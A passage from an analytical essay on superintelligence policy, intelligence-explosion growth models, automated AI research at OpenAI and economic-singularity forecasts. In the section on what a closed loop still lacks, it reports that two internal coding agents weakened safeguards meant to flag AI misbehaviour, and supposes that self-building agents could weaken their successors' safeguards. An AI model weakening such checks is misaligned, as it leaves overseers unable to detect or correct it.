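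The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions that is AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify. The advantage of drawing the line early is that a regulator who waits until a machine is far cleverer than people may be too late to act. But the ban would also cover many systems that pose modest dangers and have benefits people want, so more people would oppose it.

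The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. It will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it became law, it would not apply to a laboratory in China. It would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls, but other governments would have to agree.

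The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is already in effect but commits them to much less. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and they would not oblige a company to stop if an auditor found that it was building something dangerous.

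Trump and President Xi Jinping of China have also talked about AI, but neither country has promised to refrain from building any kind of AI system. In September, the two leaders agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, according to Condon. Trump told reporters soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. After the leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he didn't say what these would be. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes this.

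The talks could still matter, because a channel for reporting accidents gives each government some idea of how worried the other is. The two-developer example suggests that each needs to know both this and what the other is building, but they haven't agreed to any inspections.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has similar limits. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

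At the end of 2026, no law or agreement prevents anyone in the leading countries from building superintelligence. This is good evidence for weak inevitability, which concerns what happens if present policies continue, but not for strong inevitability, because nobody has yet tried to stop it with a binding agreement and failed.

### Delay and permanent prevention

People who say that nobody can stop superintelligence often mean that nobody can stop it forever. This is probably true, or at least hard to dispute, because a permanent ban would have to survive every war and change of government while computers get cheaper.

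A ban on building superintelligence may last a long time even if it can't last forever. Suppose an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. It then has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a century. It is quite likely to work as a delay, even though it will almost certainly collapse eventually. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often miss this and reason as if a delay were worthless unless it lasted forever.

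The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Researchers might learn how to control a machine cleverer than themselves, which would remove the main reason for the ban. Governments might work out how to inspect data centres, making the agreement more likely to last. But if Amodei and other optimists are right about medicine, people will die during the delay from diseases that AI would have cured.

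Delay could also make superintelligence more dangerous when it arrives. If chips kept improving during a ten-year pause on training, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and many more of them could afford to try. Some people who fear AI therefore prefer steady progress now. This is a serious objection to a pause that covers only training, but an agreement could also limit the production of advanced chips. That limit may be one of the easier parts to check, since only a few companies make them. It would be expensive, though, and even less popular than a pause on training alone, because chips have thousands of other uses.

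Strong inevitability therefore looks most plausible over centuries, but nobody can test it on that timescale, and it has little bearing on what anyone should do now. Over the next ten or twenty years it looks doubtful. In 2026 one leading developer voluntarily stopped training twice, and a government took another's best models offline in an evening. Weak inevitability is much more plausible over the same ten or twenty years, because each of those interruptions was short and work then continued.

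### The effect of believing it

Believing that nobody can stop superintelligence may help to make that true. In the two-developer example with a 20% risk, both developers hold back if each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, but both build if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to. Building then confirms each developer's doubts about the other, even though the machines, risks and rewards are the same in both cases.

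This makes Fisher and Severini's general argument, that belief in AGI creates pressure to get there first, somewhat more precise. Historians of technology have noticed the same thing elsewhere. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but that it has "real consequences" when influential people believe it does.

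The atomic bomb is the best-known example. Physicists urged the United States to study it in 1939 because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat then left the American project, but almost everyone else stayed, even though the original reason for the work was gone. The United States used two bombs in August 1945.

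Mistaken beliefs can also hold a technology back. Maas reports that for centuries hardly anyone in England invested in mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This belief kept people away from a profitable machine without any enforcement, so a real ban on superintelligence might not require policing every data centre, at least while most developers expected the others to obey.

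Borretti thinks the belief in inevitability also affects people who aren't racing. An executive who holds it decides to build superintelligence first and build it well, while a safety researcher tries to make it safe, even if that may be impossible, and never considers campaigning against it. If he is right, many of the people best placed to argue for stopping have ruled it out in advance. However, the employees who publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill show that this is no longer true of everyone in the industry.

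The effect has limits. In the example, a developer who puts the risk of disaster below 10% will build whatever it expects its rival to do, so persuading it that the race can be stopped would not change its decision. According to Condon, Trump thinks that fears about AI are overblown. A leader with that view would probably go ahead even if he didn't believe that China will build superintelligence anyway, though that belief gives him an extra reason to do so.

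## Does AI that improves AI lead to runaway progress?

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without specifying how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A simple growth model shows what those quantities would have to be for progress to run away. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of its research AI does, which provide some evidence to compare with the model.

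Suppose researchers at an AI company find a way to run their best model on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on its existing chips. If those copies do AI research, the company has in effect doubled its research staff and should find the next improvement sooner. Other discoveries reduce the computing power needed for training, so the next model can also be more capable.

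Writers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, call this a software intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares it with two broader kinds. In one, AI also designs better chips. In the other, called "full-stack", AI and robots also build more chip factories. The broader kinds might start more gradually but could continue after software stopped improving. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries.

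### A model of the loop

Economists who study growth often use an equation like this one, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and R is the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the research staff raises the growth rate by about 52% rather than 100%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If b is 0.5, each doubling of the software's efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29% if effort stays the same.

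The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r. Over the long run, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in step with A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), so progress accelerates only if a is greater than b, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of making improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

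If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, then r = 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time of 6 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.1)), or about 90 months, so the equation gives infinitely efficient software after roughly seven and a half years.

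If b = 0.75 instead, then r = 0.8. Efficiency still rises without limit, but each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

### Why "accelerating" need not mean "overnight"

The table shows the total time for each case, including a borderline case in which r is 1 and every doubling takes six months.

| Gain in software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
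| 8 times | 17 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| About 1,000 times | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| About 1 million times | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |
| About 1 billion times | 6.5 years | 15 years | 99 years |

Even in the runaway case, a thousandfold gain takes nearly four years. Progress is fastest at the end, when a doubling still takes three months. That would give governments some time to react, if they could tell what was happening.

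They might not be able to tell whether progress is accelerating or slowing. After three doublings, the accelerating case is only about three months ahead of the slowing one, and measurements of software efficiency are much too rough to show a gap that small reliably. By the time the two cases were easy to tell apart, the software would already have improved enormously.

Even in the slowing case, progress is not much slower than what people achieved with growing budgets. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes a little under seven years.

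No software can become infinitely efficient, because every calculation takes some time and energy. As software approaches its limits, improvements must get harder, r must fall below 1, and the curve must flatten like one of Modis's S-curves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement remain in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If they are right, physical limits would leave room for an explosion before ending it.

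Such estimates are very uncertain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden also estimated the limits of software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), mainly by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of them called the results "especially speculative". If the limit were a millionfold gain, progress in the r = 1.2 case would reach it in about five and a half years and then stop.

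### Estimates of r

Nobody can directly measure r for AI that does research, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Instead, researchers estimate r by comparing the human effort that went into a field with how much its software improved. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 were about 0.8 for a leading chess program and 1.4 for image recognition, on opposite sides of the critical value.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from evidence of this kind that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The range matters more than the median. If the first doubling takes six months and a = 0.6, the whole explosion would end in about two years with an r of 3.6, while with an r of 0.4 the fourth doubling alone would take more than three years.

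The historical figures make it hard to separate the effect of hiring more researchers from the effect of adding more chips, because AI companies did both at the same time. Some of the improvement came from running more and larger experiments, so crediting all of it to the researchers overestimates what extra researchers could do with the same chips.

Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Anyone who accepts these odds should expect dramatic acceleration, but not the overnight transformation that the word "explosion" suggests.

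### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude greater than ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth often slows down. For example, a famous model from 1960 had world population reaching infinity by 2026, but with that year almost over, the population is a little more than eight billion.

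Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He also cites Nicholas Bloom and his fellow economists, who found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more money and people into the research.

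This is strong evidence that b is greater than zero, but the loop accelerates whenever b is smaller than a. Semiconductors are an encouraging example for believers in an explosion, because chips improved far more than research effort rose. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort was just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5.

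This means that showing each new idea takes more research effort than the last isn't enough to refute the explosion. But it doesn't show that r is also high for AI software, and a transistor count isn't a measure of intelligence.

Thorstad's evidence counts more strongly against Nick Bostrom's version. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at 18 months its intelligence is infinite. Bostrom assumed that a constant amount of effort would keep doubling a system's intelligence at regular intervals. This sets b at zero in the growth equation, and Bloom's figures count against that. Davidson and his co-writers get slower explosions because they assume that improvements get harder.

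Thorstad also argues that improvements in hardware don't produce proportional gains in intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites a finding that exponential gains in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but computers clearly didn't become 33 million times more intelligent.

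Part of this depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Still, Thorstad is right that efficiency and intelligence are different. A billionfold gain in efficiency might produce a billion times as many competent researchers without making any of them a billion times cleverer.

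### Walsh's doubts about self-improvement

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, made several related objections. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway progress would follow.

One of Walsh's arguments is that a machine could improve itself forever without getting very far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the gains add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., and the machine never exceeds twice its original intelligence. The sum is right, but it assumes that gains shrink much faster than in the r = 0.8 case, where efficiency grows without limit. He needs evidence that AI research is running out of ideas that quickly, and its record since 2016 suggests it is not.

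Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped anyone design better neural networks. This was a good objection in 2016, but speech recognition isn't the skill a machine needs for AI research. Today's models write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs, and getting better at those tasks helps build the next model.

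Walsh also borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast, which Walsh thought would still be unlikely to play chess. The growth model treats more copies of an AI as more research effort. But if the AI systems couldn't make a certain kind of discovery at all, running twice as many wouldn't help, and *a* would be close to zero for that part of the work. The model therefore applies only once AI can do every essential part of the job.

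He thought human intelligence was nothing special and so was unlikely to be a tipping point. But people currently do the research that improves AI, which makes the point at which machines can take over that research special. His appeal to fundamental limits is less damaging. Some problems have no general solution that a computer could find, but people can't solve them either, and a machine could far surpass us without solving them.

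In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to the recent philosophical critics. They defend strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning, but also fall back on a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. The growth model supports that middle position, since a burst of progress can be dangerous even if it soon slows down.

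### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

Researchers test most ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Suppose 10% of a research project's time goes to experiments that must run for a fixed number of hours, so AI can't speed them up. If AI makes the other 90% ten times faster, the whole project takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, which is about five times faster. Even if AI makes the other 90% instantaneous, the project still takes 10% of the original time, so it can't go more than ten times faster. If the experiments take up half the time, the limit is two times faster.

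A tenfold gain would still be extraordinary, because it would allow a decade of research in a year. Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" raises that possibility. It also raises the possibility of a decade of research in a month, but that would require a 120-fold gain.

Eth and Davidson take this seriously and examine two obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing improvements often takes experiments that use a lot of computing power. Their main answer is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the fixed 10% may shrink. A test that needed a thousand chips last year might need five hundred this year. In the r = 1.2 case, a doubling still takes three months after nearly four years, so training runs of a few months wouldn't slow progress much until then.

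But companies don't usually keep their experiments the same size. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it near the scale at which they mean to use it, and the tests grow as the best models do. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers could substitute for computing power, which would let the loop run. In one version of their analysis, researchers could, but in the version that accounted for the growing scale of the best models, they couldn't. Four companies don't provide enough data to choose between the two versions with confidence.

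Some recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so they evidently had experiments waiting.

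OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their best coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If they would find those two losses equally bad, they value a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their colleagues. One would expect this if computing power limited their work more than staffing did, though people aren't always good at predicting what they would miss.

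These considerations make a tenfold speed-up more plausible than a hundredfold one. They don't rule out the loop, because nobody knows how small the fixed part could become if machines redesigned the experiments. Loops that include chip design and chip factories would also loosen the constraint, but only as fast as new factories could be built.

### How much AI research machines already do

OpenAI reports that its coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked before June 2026, but that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

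These figures measure effort, but an agent can run for hours and achieve nothing, so success rates are more informative. OpenAI released a second report on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimates how often agents finished a research task without human help.

| Research tasks | Period | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
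| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August–October 2026 | 25% |

The agents' success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. But as EconoTimes noted, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rates would rise even without better agents if researchers had learned to pick tasks that suit them, and would understate the improvement if researchers had started assigning more ambitious tasks.

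The last two rows show why extrapolating from the average can mislead. A company whose agents are excellent at watching training runs still needs engineers to write the code that serves its models. As agents take over the easy parts of a job, the remaining parts make up a growing share of it. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

A success rate of 46% is also further from full automation than it sounds. If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time, people would still have 54% of the work to do and would work about 1.9 times as fast. In reality, somebody has to find out which tasks failed. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the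 time of writing. The speed-up is probably greater now, but engineering is only one part of research.

People chose the tasks that OpenAI's agents attempted, so the success rates don't show whether agents could pick worthwhile projects themselves. This ability would matter a great deal in a closed loop, because if experiments are the scarce resource, a company gains little from a million AI researchers who can't tell which ones are worth running.

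### Has progress sped up?

If automated research is already having a large effect, AI should be improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, is one way to check. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and by about 15 a year after that.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, some straight and some bending upward, to past data from the index and three other measures, including METR's time horizon. It then compared how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

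The timing suggests that self-improvement wasn't the cause. The faster trend began in 2024, when AI could do little research of its own. Epoch AI credits reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies had only just begun spending heavily on training them, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. If this explains the acceleration, it may be a one-time increase in the pace of progress rather than the start of a continuing speed-up.

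A second acceleration would be a better sign of the loop if it started after agents took on a large share of the work in mid-2026 and was too large for the growth in computing power to explain. It would still be hard to interpret, because the index has no natural unit. Walsh noted in 2016 that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the shape of any such curve depends partly on how people measure intelligence.

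### What forecasters expect from automated research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so a model that used twice the computing power, with algorithms twice as efficient, would count as a fourfold gain. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

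Both groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' estimate, oddly, hardly changed, at 20.5%. The experts may have expected this achievement anyway, or they may have thought that computing power would limit progress. Most of the experts did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, a couple of different answers could have changed any of these medians.

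The survey also asked about extreme changes in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, because the superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers, and human intervention, to slow the effects outside the laboratory. The two groups therefore nearly agreed about the narrow singularity, in AI research, but disagreed sharply about the broad one.

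### What a closed loop still lacks

Several companies are trying to build AI that improves AI. OpenAI reported in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios reported that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to use its research system first on its own designs.

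People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

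Some of these gaps may close soon. An agent that can do a week's work without help needs fewer interventions, and a company could train models to plan research by showing them which past projects succeeded. But that feedback arrives slowly, because it may take two years to find out whether a research direction was worth two years of work. There are also far fewer past projects to learn from than examples of working code.

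Trust is another obstacle. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent that builds its own successor could also weaken its successor's safeguards or pass on its own faults, and people would find this harder to detect as the work sped up. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

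As long as companies check their agents' work, research will include human work that is hard to speed up. If checking takes 5% of research time and can't be sped up at all, research can go at most twenty times faster. A company could remove that limit by no longer checking, but it would then be letting AI improve AI without human checks before anyone knew whether the AI researchers could be trusted. A rival that kept checking would fall behind.

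## How quickly does better AI change the economy?

A singularity in the broad sense would require extraordinarily fast change on farms, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in AI laboratories. Economists usually measure this by the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. American GDP has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, a rate that doubles it in 29 years. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) set the threshold for a singularity at 20% a year, which would double GDP in less than four years.

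### Workers that can be copied

In an ordinary economy, investment can buy more machines but not more people. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. Optimists expect AI to remove this limit, because a company could copy a trained AI engineer onto new chips in minutes, whereas a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Robots would supply the physical labour, including building chip factories, power stations and more robots, so every increase in output would pay for more AI and robot workers.

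Suppose machines do all the work. Each year, after replacing the ones that wear out, they produce goods worth 30% of their own value. If people consume a third of this and turn the rest into new machines, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, and so does output. Nobody has to invent anything for this to continue. If the machines also improve themselves through research, the 30% rises and growth accelerates.

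*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and finds that economists' estimates of AI's effect differ enormously. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Daron Acemoglu estimates that realistic near-term adoption will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The estimates differ largely because Korinek assumes AI that can do nearly everything, while Acemoglu looks at what companies can profitably use soon.

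Even committed optimists have doubts about this step. In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped write Mechanize's essay on inevitability, gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100, assuming someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling the machines could prevent such growth.

### The tasks that hold output back

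Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people take decades to adopt a new technology. Many economists also object that total output depends on the tasks that machines can't do, which would be true even if everyone adopted AI overnight.

A simple example is an economy of 100 workers in which people always want equal amounts of software and nursing. Each worker produces one unit a year, so 50 programmers and 50 nurses produce 50 units of each. AI then makes programmers ten times as productive. People still want equal amounts of both, so most of the programmers retrain as nurses. About 9 programmers and 91 nurses now produce about 91 units of each. Output has risen by 82%, although half of the economy became ten times as productive.

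If software needed no workers, all 100 people would nurse, and output would be double its starting level. If that doubling took twenty years, output would grow about 3.5% a year and then stop growing. Nursing would also take up nearly all spending, because software would be almost free. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services whose productivity barely rises become relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper.

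Optimists can answer that robots will learn to do nursing. If people were still needed for only 10% of the original work, output could rise up to tenfold, which would mean growth of about 12% a year for twenty years. If people were needed for none of it, that limit would disappear. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far and how fast the share of work that needs people will shrink.

People might also accept more software and less nursing, though Nordhaus notes that they "cannot eat the electronic output." He measures their willingness to switch with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, people buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that they spend a larger share of their money on it, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves towards that of computing. If it is below 1, they spend a smaller share, and further progress in computing eventually adds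 little to economic growth. The same reasoning applies to companies choosing between computers and workers.

In one of his simulations, the elasticity between computers and workers is 1.25 and computers improve by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive, but only after about 70 years. The number of workers stays constant, so the explosion comes entirely from companies relying more and more on computers.

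Energy and materials could also limit growth. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, so an economy can grow without its use of resources growing in proportion. But nobody has found a comparable saving in making steel or growing wheat.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed seven tests for signs of an approaching singularity in official statistics, one based on what people buy and six based on how companies produce things. In 2015, American data passed two of them.

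| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2015 | Data that bear on it now |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | No | Household spending and prices by type of good |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Output per hour worked: no break from recent levels |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes | Share of income not paid to workers: still rising |
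| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a growing rate | No | Equipment prices and wages; memory chips have recently become dearer |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | No | Capital stock, adjusted for quality, compared with GDP |
| Computers, software and other information capital make up a growing share of all capital | Yes | Software and research: still a rising share |
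| Wages grow faster | No | Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in his model. Capital's share of income would get there around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century. These estimates assume that the trends won't accelerate, which optimists dispute. The calculation shows that a singularity wasn't visible in 2015, but it is little help in judging whether one could begin later.

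Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies tests like these to current data. As of 1 July 2026, two of its 12 indicators showed "strong" evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, much the same pair that Nordhaus found in 2015. Both trends began well before ChatGPT. The method compares recent figures with a baseline trend that goes flat after 2010, so an old trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing.

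One of the lab's new indicators comes close to measuring whether robots are building robots. It estimates the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ultimately goes to machines and other capital, rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labour. The share is flat or falling slightly. Real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, are another useful indicator because they could rise early. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Real rates are high, but not clearly outside their historical range.

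Economists don't agree on what some of the other tests should show. Nordhaus expects capital to grow faster than output, but the Stanford researchers left this test out because better machines could eventually make output grow faster than capital. Wages soar in Nordhaus's simulation, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income, whereas in Korinek's model wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. So economists couldn't tell from rising or falling wages whether a singularity was coming.

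### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Their paper is a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Respondents forecast American economic growth twice, first taking everything into account and then assuming "rapid" AI progress up to 2030.

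The rapid scenario is close to AGI. In it, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
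| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines can do most things better than people by 2030, the median economist expects annual growth of only 3.5% two decades later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than it would otherwise be. The United States last averaged more than 3.5% growth over a whole decade in 1992–2001. But the economists weren't very sure. Their median range for growth in this scenario, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, ran from 1% to 7%. Some of the AI experts expected more than 10%.

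In the rapid scenario, the same economists expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth. Many people would find such a society very different from today's, even with economic growth of 3.5%.

Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth. New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and the population is ageing. Some also noted that no developed country has ever sustained growth above 10%. This last reason is weak in the rapid scenario, because no country has ever had machines that could do most of its work. The time needed to build power stations and factories is a better reason, although robots might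 eventually shorten it.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Karger and colleagues found that respondents' growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about whether it would arrive. A breakthrough might therefore change many people's forecasts about AI without changing their forecasts about growth very much.

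Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the organisers contacted completed the survey. Just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group the organisers had identified as well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but as with LEAP, reweighting can't correct for who chose to spend about eight hours on questions about AI.

### The record so far

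AI's clearest effect on the American economy has come from the money spent on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The boom had therefore raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

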